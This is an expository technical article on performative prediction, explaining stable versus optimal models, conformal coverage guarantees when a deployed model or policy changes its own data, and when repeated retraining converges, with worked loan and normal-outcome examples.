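# Performative prediction and coverage guarantees for policies that change their own outcomes

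## Background: models that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the data they predict. The usual example is a bank that trains a model on past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, then charges applicants with high estimates a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have paid off a cheaper one. The bank fitted its model to outcomes at the old rates, but it now collects outcomes at the new ones. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with this case.

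In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out another effect a loan model can have. Customers who know a model scores them may change their payment patterns to get a better score. The bank could perhaps account for the interest rate by making it an input to the model. This gaming is harder to fix because it breaks the correlations the model learned from old records.

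Feedback can also make a forecast wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. One predicts readmission, and a high score triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the forecast fails. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

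Long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast undermines it by changing the behaviour it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts in the same year, answered that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so if R is continuous, there is some forecast ŷ for which R(ŷ) = ŷ, and that forecast comes true when published.

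The 1954 proofs established that a correct public forecast exists only in a simple case, and they did not give a method for finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplied an efficient method for finding forecasts that affect people's outcomes but not their recorded features.

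### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Let θ denote the parameters of a model and Z a data point, usually a pair of features X and outcome Y. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and their repayments once model θ sets the rates. D(θ) depends only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model again gives the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed in between. This is a strong assumption for a loan book, since last year's defaults stay on people's records. Some extensions of the framework drop it.

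A loss function ℓ(Z;θ) measures how badly model θ does on Z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z;θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ does two jobs, since it makes the forecasts and it also shapes the data. Perdomo and colleagues separate the jobs with the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(θ,θ′) = E[ℓ(Z;θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

which is the expected loss of model θ′ on data caused by model θ. A bank that has deployed θ can estimate DPR(θ,θ′) for any candidate θ′ by scoring the candidate on loans it has already made. It cannot learn DPR(θ′,θ′) in this way, because nobody has yet borrowed at the rates that θ′ would set.

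A model θ is performatively stable if no θ′ has a lower DPR(θ,θ′), that is, if θ is the best model for the data its deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A bank with a stable model can refit it on its own loans and get the same model back. Refitting an optimal model may well produce a different one that fits the existing loans better but performs worse once the bank deploys it.

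Stability is also the easier property to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, data from a single deployment are enough, whereas a check of optimality has to compare every model on the distribution that it would itself cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting the performative risk. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ,θ) + [DPR(θ,θ) − DPR(φ,θ)].

They call the first term learning, which means fitting the data as they are. They call the bracketed term steering, which is the change in loss from moving the data. Ordinary retraining tries to reduce only the first term.

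### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. A feature X is either +1 or −1. A model with parameter θ forecasts that a coin will land heads (Y = 1) with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, and the loss is squared error. The number μ measures how much the feature itself affects the probability of heads, and ε measures how much the forecast affects it. We set both to 0.2.

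Since (Y − ½)² is always ¼ and X² is always 1, the decoupled risk comes out as

DPR(θ,θ′) = ¼ − 2(μ + εθ)θ′ + θ′².

For a fixed deployed θ, the best θ′ is μ + εθ. Without feedback, this is μ = 0.2, the ordinary supervised solution. A stable model must be the best θ′ for the data it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. Repeated risk minimization, which retrains the model in rounds, moves θ from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 towards this value. To find the optimal model, we set θ′ = θ before minimizing. The risk becomes ¼ − 2μθ + (1−2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1−2ε) ≈ 0.333.

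| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The ordinary model does not account for the effect of its own forecast on the coin, so heads come up more often than it predicts. The stable model accounts for this effect exactly, so its forecast matches the frequency of heads. The optimal model's forecast is almost seven percentage points too high, which loses some accuracy, but the higher forecast also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Anyone who retrained on the data from the optimal model would move θ back to 0.267 and end up with a higher loss.

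The stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one in this example, but it can be much worse with other parameter values. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, set μ to zero, so that the feature alone carries no information about the outcome and only the forecast affects the coin's bias. For ε between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges to θ = 0, the model with the highest performative risk. At ε = 0.8, for example, the stable model forecasts 50% for every coin, every coin is fair, and the risk is 0.25. A model with θ = 0.5 forecasts heads with certainty when X = +1 and tails with certainty when X = −1. It is right 90% of the time, and its risk is 0.10.

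Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every bounded test of calibration on the data it causes and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Agreement between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model is good to deploy. Similarly, an interval at a stable model can have exactly the right coverage and still be far wider than the interval possible under another model.

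### Split conformal calibration

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, and the usual target is 1−α, for instance 90% with α = 0.1. Split conformal calibration reaches the target without assuming that the model is any good. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic version:

1. Fit a model f on one part of the data.
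2. On n other data points, the calibration set, compute the errors |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the errors and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up.
4. For a new case with features x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, k is 90. If there are fewer than nine points at the same target, k exceeds n, and the interval must be the whole real line to keep the guarantee.

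The proof ranks the new case's error together with the n old ones. If every ordering of the n+1 errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, so (barring ties) it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1). This probability is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of f, but a bad model gives large errors and therefore a wide interval. Step 2 can also use another score of how badly a case fits the model, such as the error divided by an estimate of the local noise, which lets the width vary from case to case. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even a score made of random noise keeps the guarantee, though the resulting sets are useless.

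The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Loans made at last year's rates, followed by a loan at this year's rate, generally are not. The new error then comes from a different distribution, so its rank among the old errors may no longer be uniform. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) starts from the observation that a guarantee calibrated on one fixed distribution may not hold on the distribution that the deployed predictor causes.

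Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over calibration samples. A bank has only one such sample, and its coverage on all future loans depends on which sample it drew. For independent draws without ties, and with (1−α)(n+1) a whole number, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). For the bank's target, the mean is 90%, and the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration loans and about one with 999. A bank that wants at least 90% coverage with high probability can use the same method at a slightly stricter level. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the sample's ranked errors settle near their true values.

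The guarantee also averages over test cases. Suppose two thirds of borrowers are salaried and their intervals cover the true outcome 95% of the time, while the other third are self-employed and theirs cover it 80% of the time. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but a self-employed borrower's outcome falls outside the interval 20% of the time, twice the nominal rate of 10%.

### Policies, episodes and returns

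So far the bank has made one decision per borrower, but banks often make a series of them, such as raising a credit limit one month and offering a payment holiday the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state (the borrower's balance and payment record), the decision-maker takes an action, and the process produces a reward and a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as the life of one loan, and the return is the sum of its rewards. When episodes have no natural end, the sum usually discounts later rewards so that it stays finite. Policy-dependent environments extend the distribution map to this model by letting the probabilities of rewards and next states depend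 on the policy, which they do not in the textbook version.

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, distinguish a confidence interval, which gives a range for the mean return, from a prediction interval, which aims to contain the return itself. They note that most existing methods for evaluating policies give only a single estimate of the mean return, and that the several papers that add an interval give a confidence interval for that mean. Suppose that 400 past episodes have returns that follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. A 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 98.4 to 101.6, while an interval that contains the next episode's return with probability 90% runs from about 67 to 133. Someone who used the confidence interval to predict the next return would be right about 7% of the time. With a hundred times as many episodes, the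 confidence interval would be a tenth as wide, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because more data do not make single episodes less variable.

Whether to use the mean return or the return interval depends on the decision. The bank needs the mean to learn whether a lending policy pays on average, but it needs the interval to hold enough capital against one large loan. A doctor treating one patient also needs the interval. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* that a treatment policy can look beneficial on average and still have adverse effects in particular groups of patients.

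Conformal prediction still applies if one treats a whole episode as a single data point, with the starting state as X and the return as Y. Steps within an episode can depend on each other as long as the episodes are exchangeable. Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment are exchangeable if their starting states are drawn in the same way. Infinite-horizon discounted returns are harder to handle because they can never be observed in full. Gan and colleagues fill in the missing tail with draws from a learned model of the return, so their coverage guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

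A cumulative cost works the same way, with costs in place of rewards. Usually only an upper limit matters, and then one can rank the total costs of past episodes directly. With 99 exchangeable past episodes, the next episode's total cost is at most the 90th smallest past total with probability at least 90%.

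## Choosing the distribution that a guarantee refers to

When a model changes its own data, a 90% coverage guarantee is incomplete unless it specifies which deployed model causes the outcomes. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model every January and expects the yearly changes to get smaller. It could guarantee coverage for loans under the current model, next year's model, or the model that retraining eventually settles on, or for all its loans over the next twenty years combined. These guarantees need different data, and an interval that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

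### Four targets

The easiest distribution to target is the one that the current policy produces, assuming nobody changes the policy. This suits an operator who will run one version for much longer than it takes to collect outcomes under it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of its suggestion model and collect data for the next training step, whereas a bank may wait years to see whether a loan defaults. But a system with fast feedback may also change fast. By Cursor's account, its coding agent Composer gets a new checkpoint every five hours, and a guarantee for one checkpoint stops applying when the next replaces it.

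A regulator or risk committee that must approve an update before its use wants coverage for the distribution after the update. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) deals with planned changes to medical devices that contain AI software. In an earlier notice, the FDA (2024) recommended that a change control plan describe the modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. The modified version has no outcomes yet, so an interval for its future outcomes has to rely on older outcomes and an assumption about how much the update will change them.

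*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* aims for *coverage at the stable point*, on the grounds that operators retrain deployed systems until they stabilize. This target suits someone who wants an interval that will still be valid once retraining has settled. It requires data collected under a model close to the stable one, and a bound on how much the remaining distance matters. The target makes less sense if the world also drifts for outside reasons, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) study in *Partially Performative Prediction*, because the stable model then changes from round to round and retraining has to keep up with it.

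Finally, an insurer that pays a fixed sum for every missed outcome may care only about the total number of misses over many deployments. The target is then average coverage over the sequence. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the interval after each hit or miss, which achieves the right long-run coverage without assumptions about the distribution. This method requires outcomes to keep arriving and guarantees nothing for any single deployed policy. For example, coverage of 85% in one year and 95% in the next meets a 90% target.

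### Freezing the policy

For the current policy, ordinary split conformal calibration is enough if outcomes respond to the policy but not to the interval. The order of the steps matters:

1. Choose a policy θ by any method, using any data.
2. Deploy it, and fix both the policy and the score.
3. Collect n new outcomes from D(θ) and compute their scores.
4. Set the interval from the ranked scores, and leave θ in place while the interval is in use.

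The n calibration scores and the next score are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the ranking argument applies unchanged and coverage is at least 1−α. The proof involves only one model, so it does not require a stable point or a limit on sensitivity, which compares the distributions caused by two different models. The same argument applies to a return interval when the data points are fresh episodes run under the frozen policy.

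The training data can come from a different distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues require only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable given the training data. The bank can fit its model to loans at last year's rates, as long as it calibrates on loans at this year's rates.

The lender can't use the calibration loans to choose the model. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone voids the guarantee by picking whichever of two fitted models has the lower error on the calibration set. An operator who calibrates after every round of retraining and freezes the first policy whose interval looks narrow enough makes much the same mistake, because some samples give narrow intervals by luck. Calibrating on a new sample collected after the decision restores the guarantee.

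### An example with normal outcomes

Suppose a model without features predicts the same value θ for every case. Once it is in use, the outcome Y is normal with mean 1 + θ/2 and variance 1. The score is |y − θ|, and retraining sets θ to the mean of the latest outcomes. If θ starts at 0, the outcomes have mean 1, so retraining sets θ to 1. The mean then rises to 1.5, and further retraining moves θ to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on. θ approaches 2, where the prediction equals the mean outcome.

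Suppose an operator is about to replace θ = 0 with θ = 1. Stale calibration scores the new model on outcomes observed under θ = 0, which have mean 1. The errors are standard normal, and 90% are smaller than 1.645 in size, so the interval runs from −0.645 to 2.645. But deploying the model moves the mean to 1.5. The outcome then falls above the interval 12.6% of the time and below it 1.6% of the time, so coverage is 85.8%.

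Fresh calibration requires waiting for outcomes under θ = 1. The errors on those outcomes have mean 0.5, and an interval needs a half-width of 1.839 to contain 90% of them. The table assumes a calibration sample large enough to ignore sampling noise.

| Deployed θ | Mean of Y | Stale half-width | Stale coverage | Fresh half-width | Fresh coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.645 | 85.8% | 1.839 | 90% |
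| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.645 | 88.9% | 1.696 | 90% |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.645 | 89.7% | 1.658 | 90% |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 1.645 | 90% | 1.645 | 90% |

The stale half-width is the same in every row because retraining always centres the model on the old outcomes. The operator cannot tell from the calibration data that coverage will fall short. With each update, the shortfall shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size, although the shift in the mean only halves. This happens because, when the mean moves up slightly, the interval loses outcomes at the top but gains almost as many at the bottom.

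Sampling noise can easily hide the later shortfalls. Even with 999 calibration points, coverage varies by about one percentage point between samples, so the 0.3-point loss at the third update is too small to matter at that sample size. With only 49 fresh outcomes, coverage is right on average, but its standard deviation across calibration samples is 4.2 points, as large as the shortfall from using stale data at the first update.

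The fresh intervals are wider because the score makes them symmetric around a prediction that is now too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe calibrating the two ends of an interval separately, each with a miss rate of at most α/2. For θ = 1, this interval would run from −0.145 to 3.145, with a half-width of 1.645 again. The operator can report it and still use θ = 1 to make decisions, since by assumption the outcomes don't respond to the interval.

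If the slope is 1 instead of ½, the mean of Y is 1 + θ. No model is stable, because the mean is always one unit above the prediction, so each retraining raises θ by one. Fresh calibration still gives 90% coverage for any θ that the operator freezes, with a half-width of 2.28. Stale calibration covers about 74% at every update.

With the slope at ½, stale calibration meets the target for average coverage in the long run, even though coverage is below 90% under every policy in the sequence. The shortfalls over all updates add up to only about 5.6 percentage points. If each update produces the same number of outcomes, average coverage is 89.7% over the first 20 updates and approaches 90% as the sequence continues.

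### What old data can guarantee about the next policy

An operator who can't wait for fresh outcomes needs a limit on the damage from stale ones. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* proves that if g caused the calibration data and h is the model now deployed, coverage is at least

1 − α − TV(D(h), D(g)),

where TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The proof is short. Calibration guarantees 1−α for a new case from D(g), and "the interval contains the outcome" is an event, so its probability changes by at most TV when the case comes from D(h) instead.

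This bound can be very cautious. In the example with slope ½, the distance at the first update is 0.197, so the bound guarantees only 70.3% coverage, while the true coverage is 85.8%. The bound allows for the event whose probability changes most, and the probability of falling in a centred interval changes much less. An operator can still use the bound to guarantee 90% coverage by calibrating at a stricter level. At the third update the distance is about 0.05, so calibrating on the old data at 95% is enough, with a half-width of 1.96 instead of the 1.658 that fresh data would give. At the second update the half-width rises to about 3.5, and at the first no finite interval is enough, because the distance exceeds the allowed miss rate of 10%.

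(The paper runs simulations on the same family of normal outcomes and uses L for the slope. The sensitivity in total variation is only about 0.4 times the slope, or 0.2 here, so treating the slope as L is valid but pessimistic.)

A more precise method works if the policy affects outcomes only through actions that the operator records. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with data from a safe policy and an untested new policy. They weight each past observation by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the safe one. Suppose the bank offered one type of applicant 8% interest a fifth of the time and 12% otherwise, and now plans to offer 8% three fifths of the time. Each old loan at 8% then gets a weight of 3, and each old loan at 12% gets a weight of 1/2. If the bank had never offered 8%, it would have no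 loans at that rate to reweight.

Prinster and colleagues cap this ratio, which keeps the deployed policy close enough to the safe one for the old data to be informative. They choose the cap so that the expected loss stays below a tolerance set by the user, where the loss can be a missed outcome. Their calibration accounts for using the same data to select the policy. Earlier conformal methods could give valid prediction sets for a policy fixed in advance, but lost the guarantee when someone used those sets to choose the policy.

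The reweighting method assumes that the environment is stationary, an assumption that performative feedback may violate. If repayment depends only on the rate a borrower receives, the method handles the self-fulfilling effect of high rates. It fails if applicants change their payment patterns because they know how the new model scores them, since last year's records include no one who was reacting to that model.

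*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* also tests stale calibration on applicants who react in this way, using real borrower records from a public credit-scoring dataset and simulated manipulation. As the manipulation gets stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on the original records falls well below the 90% target, while their width hardly changes. Repeated retraining followed by fresh calibration keeps coverage close to 90%, but the intervals are much wider when manipulation is strong. Because retraining also changes the model, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh calibration data.

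### When a frozen policy is not enough

Freezing the policy fixes the distribution only if nothing else moves it. In Lee and Zrnic's model, the data at time t come from a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1−w)D(θ) + wP_t,

where P_t is an outside distribution that changes over time and w is its weight, held constant here for simplicity (they let it vary). Between times s and t, the distribution under a frozen θ moves by w·TV(P_s, P_t). By the bound above, an interval calibrated at time s loses at most that much coverage by time t. If outside forces account for a tenth of the data, the loss can't exceed ten percentage points, however violently they change.

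Lee and Zrnic also point to extensions in which earlier deployments still influence the current data. Outcomes collected just after an update can then be stale, even though the new policy was already running, because the population is still adjusting. The operator has to wait for the population to settle before calibrating.

People can also respond to the interval itself, for instance if loan officers reject applicants whose predicted range of losses extends too high. Changing the interval's width then changes the data. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for decision thresholds. The table therefore assumes that the interval does not affect outcomes, except in the last row.

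| Target | Data | Required assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, frozen | Outcomes collected after fixing the policy and score | Calibration and future cases are exchangeable, so there is no outside drift or unfinished adjustment; no limit on sensitivity and no stable point |
| Next policy, before deployment | Outcomes under an earlier policy, scored with the new model | A bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions; or effects only through recorded actions, known action probabilities, enough overlap and a stationary environment |
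| Stable policy | Outcomes under a policy close to the stable one | A stable policy exists, with bounds on sensitivity and on the distance to it |
| Average over all deployments | A long sequence of predictions, with outcomes arriving in time to adjust the interval | None on the distribution of the data; no guarantee for any single policy |

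## Whether retraining reaches a stable model

Coverage at the stable point is a useful target only if a stable model exists and retraining gets close to it. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the model affects the data and on the shape of the loss.

Repeated risk minimization starts from some model θ₀. In each round it fits the best model to the data that the last one caused:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θ,θ′).

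A model is stable when G(θ) = θ. For now, suppose that each round supplies unlimited data, so that the fit is exact.

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the response with the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, or earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth. W₁ is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If every outcome rises by half a unit, W₁ is 0.5. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

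W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

In the earlier example with normal outcomes, the mean is 1 + θ/2, so ε is ½. W₁ can be tiny even when the total variation distance is large. If all incomes in a dataset are whole dollars and each rises by one cent, W₁ is one cent, but the total variation distance is 1 because the old and new datasets share no incomes. A small ε therefore helps retraining reach a stable model, but it does not by itself limit how much an update can reduce coverage.

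### Why retraining brings models together

Two properties of the loss matter. It is β-smooth if its gradient in θ changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. It is γ-strongly convex if its curvature in θ is at least γ > 0 everywhere. The squared loss (y − θ)² has gradient 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two deployed models θ and θ′ by at most ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining on the data from θ gives the model a = G(θ), which minimizes the expected loss F on D(θ). Retraining on the data from θ′ gives b = G(θ′), which minimizes the expected loss F′ on D(θ′).

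1. Strong convexity: F is lowest at a and curves upward by at least γ. At b, its slope in the direction from a to b is therefore at least γ‖a − b‖.
2. Optimality: F′ is lowest at b, so its slope there in the same direction is zero, or negative if b lies at the edge of the allowed range. The slopes of F and F′ at b therefore differ by at least γ‖a − b‖.
3. Smoothness and sensitivity: both slopes average the same function of the data, over D(θ) in one case and D(θ′) in the other. This function changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data, and the data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average. The slopes therefore differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
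4. Together, γ‖a − b‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

Sensitivity limits how far the data distribution shifts when the model changes, smoothness limits how much that shift changes the gradient of the loss, and strong convexity limits how far the fitted model moves in response.

If ρ is below 1, each update is at most ρ times the size of the last, so the sequence converges to a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. There is only one stable model, because retraining shrinks the distance between any two different models but would leave the distance between two stable ones unchanged. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance.

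With ρ = 0.8, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value after 21 rounds, since 0.8²⁰ is 0.0115 and 0.8²¹ is 0.0092. A bank that retrains every January would need 21 years, while a system with a new checkpoint every five hours would need about four days. At ρ = 0.5 the same reduction takes 7 rounds, and at ρ = 0.99 it takes 459.

An operator doesn't know how far the starting model was from the stable one, but can bound the remaining distance using the size of the last update. If that update moved the model by s, the new model is within sρ/(1 − ρ) of the stable one. With ρ = 0.8 and an update of 0.1, the bound is 0.4, four times the update. When ρ is close to 1, a small update is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

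Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the rate ρᵗ can't be improved for ordinary retraining under these assumptions. The normal example attains this rate because ρ is ½ and each round exactly halves the distance to the stable model.

Retraining contracts faster if the model affects only part of the data. Lee and Zrnic show that when a share w of the data comes from a source the model does not affect, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − w)ρ. A loan book with ρ = 1.6 would have a factor of 0.8 if half of its data were unaffected by the model.

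### Three ways to fail

Retraining can fail to reach a stable model even when the feedback is very weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the linear loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. The expected loss of θ′ on data from θ is then εβθθ′. If θ is positive, the best θ′ is −1, and if θ is negative, the best θ′ is 1. The stable model is 0, but retraining from any other starting point, even 0.001, ends up alternating between 1 and −1. This happens for every positive ε because the loss has no curvature, so any nonzero outcome, however small, puts the best θ′ at an end of the range.

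In their other main example, the loss is (y − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. No stable model exists because the best fit is 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 whenever θ is below ½. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and both have a performative risk of 1, the worst possible. The optimal model, θ = ½, has a risk of ¼.

A third kind of failure is computational: a stable model exists, but no known method finds it in reasonable time. It needs several parameters, so it does not appear among these one-parameter cases:

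| Outcome (or its mean) under θ | Loss | Stable model | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + θ/2 | (y − θ)² | 2 | Halves the distance to 2 each round |
| −θ | (y − θ)² | 0 | Alternates between θ₀ and −θ₀ |
| εθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | βyθ | 0 | Alternates between 1 and −1 |
| 1 + 2θ | (y − θ)² | −1 | Doubles the distance to −1 each round |
| 1 + θ | (y − θ)² | None | Raises θ by one each round |
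| 0 if θ ≥ ½, otherwise 1 | (y − θ)² | None | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

A stable model can exist under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and the map is ε-sensitive for any finite ε. The threshold example fails the sensitivity condition because an arbitrarily small change in θ can flip the outcome. When the outcome is 1 + θ, there is no stable model because θ has no upper limit. If the operator caps θ at 10, retraining raises θ to 10 and keeps it there, so 10 is stable. The prediction is still one unit too low, so a model at the edge of the allowed range may be stable only because of the cap.

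Thresholds are common in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo conclude that the distribution map is discontinuous in such cases, but this doesn't always follow. If students' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, so the population's distribution changes gradually. The distribution jumps if many students share nearly the same score.

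ρ also doesn't measure the direction of the feedback. When the outcome is −θ, raising the forecast lowers the outcome, and retraining overshoots. Repeated gradient descent can avoid this by moving θ only a short way down the slope of the loss on the current data before each redeployment. With a step size of 0.1, it multiplies θ by 0.6 each round for this outcome and converges to 0. It also converges when the outcome is −3θ, where ρ is 3. When the outcome is 1 + 2θ, raising the forecast raises the outcome, and gradient steps of any size move θ away from the stable value −1.

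Another possible fix is to penalize large parameters, which raises γ and so lowers ρ, but this changes the problem. With outcome 1 + 2θ and an added penalty of 2θ², ρ falls from 2 to ⅔ and retraining converges to θ = 1. The outcome there is 3, so the model is stable under the penalized loss, but its prediction is off by 2. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable points.

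### When a stable model exists but is hard to compute

Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could find stable models where retraining fails. They proved that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but every known general method may need exponentially many steps to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is among the hardest problems in the class, so a fast algorithm for finding stable models would also give a fast way to find Nash equilibria.

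How far ρ is above 1 in the hard cases depends on the accuracy required. If δ is the error allowed in the condition for stability, hard cases exist with ρ at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001. The proof uses only squared loss, a linear response and parameters confined between 0 and 1. If the parameters had no limits, one could find the stable model by solving a set of linear equations. The limits mean that one must also work out which parameters sit at 0 or 1, and the number of combinations doubles with each added parameter.

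In that linear case, an operator with d parameters could learn the whole response from d + 1 well-chosen deployments, so the difficulty lies in computing a stable model. For nonlinear responses, Anagnostides and colleagues show that any method that learns only by deploying a model and refitting it needs, in the worst case, a number of deployments exponential in d. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

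These results concern the worst case. With one parameter in a bounded range and a continuous response, bisection finds a stable model at any ρ. Each step deploys the middle value, checks whether refitting moves it up or down, and keeps the half in that direction. When ρ is at most 1, Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for any number of parameters. This includes the case where the outcome is −θ, in which ρ is exactly 1 and ordinary retraining alternates forever.

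That algorithm uses exact knowledge of each induced distribution. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) get a similar result from finite samples. They find a stable mixture, then average its models into a single stable one. This method works for any ρ up to and including 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of deployments grows with d·log(1/δ), where δ is now the allowed excess loss. It doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, so the method is most useful for small models with ρ near 1, where ordinary retraining may take hundreds of rounds. For a model with millions of parameters and a ρ of 0.5, ordinary retraining needs far fewer deployments.

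### Retraining on real data

With a finite sample each round, the retrained model fluctuates around the stable model instead of settling on it. In the normal example with 100 outcomes per round, each fit has a standard error of 0.1, and θ eventually varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the slope were 0.9 instead of ½, the standard deviation around the new stable value would be about 0.23, because errors from earlier rounds would take longer to fade.

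Perdomo and colleagues show that if ρ is below ½ and the samples are large enough, retraining comes within δ of the stable model and stays there with high probability. The sample size they require in each round grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus the outcome. With ten features and εδ = 0.1, that is on the order of 10¹¹ loans. The number is this large because the proof requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution in W₁, while a good fit requires only an accurate average gradient.

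Later analyses of stochastic gradient descent avoid this exponent. The method draws one case from the current model's distribution, takes a small gradient step and redeploys. Farina and Perdomo report that the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps, provided that ρ is below 1 and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Halving the typical distance therefore takes about four times as many steps. The condition on ρ is also weaker than the original condition for exact gradient steps, which required ε below γ/(β + γ) even for tiny steps, compared with γ/β for full retraining.

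Reusing old data can also speed up retraining. Khorsandi and colleagues fit each new model to a combination of the datasets from earlier rounds. For the outcome −θ, averaging the last two datasets turns the repeating sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, −1, 0, 0.5, −0.25, which converges to 0. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss caused by its own deployment. Adding more rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that, under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no such combination can guarantee a rate better than (ρ/2)ᵗ. At ρ = 0.8, a scheme that achieved this rate would cut the distance to the stable model to 1% of its initial value in about five or six rounds, instead of the 21 needed when retraining on only the latest data.

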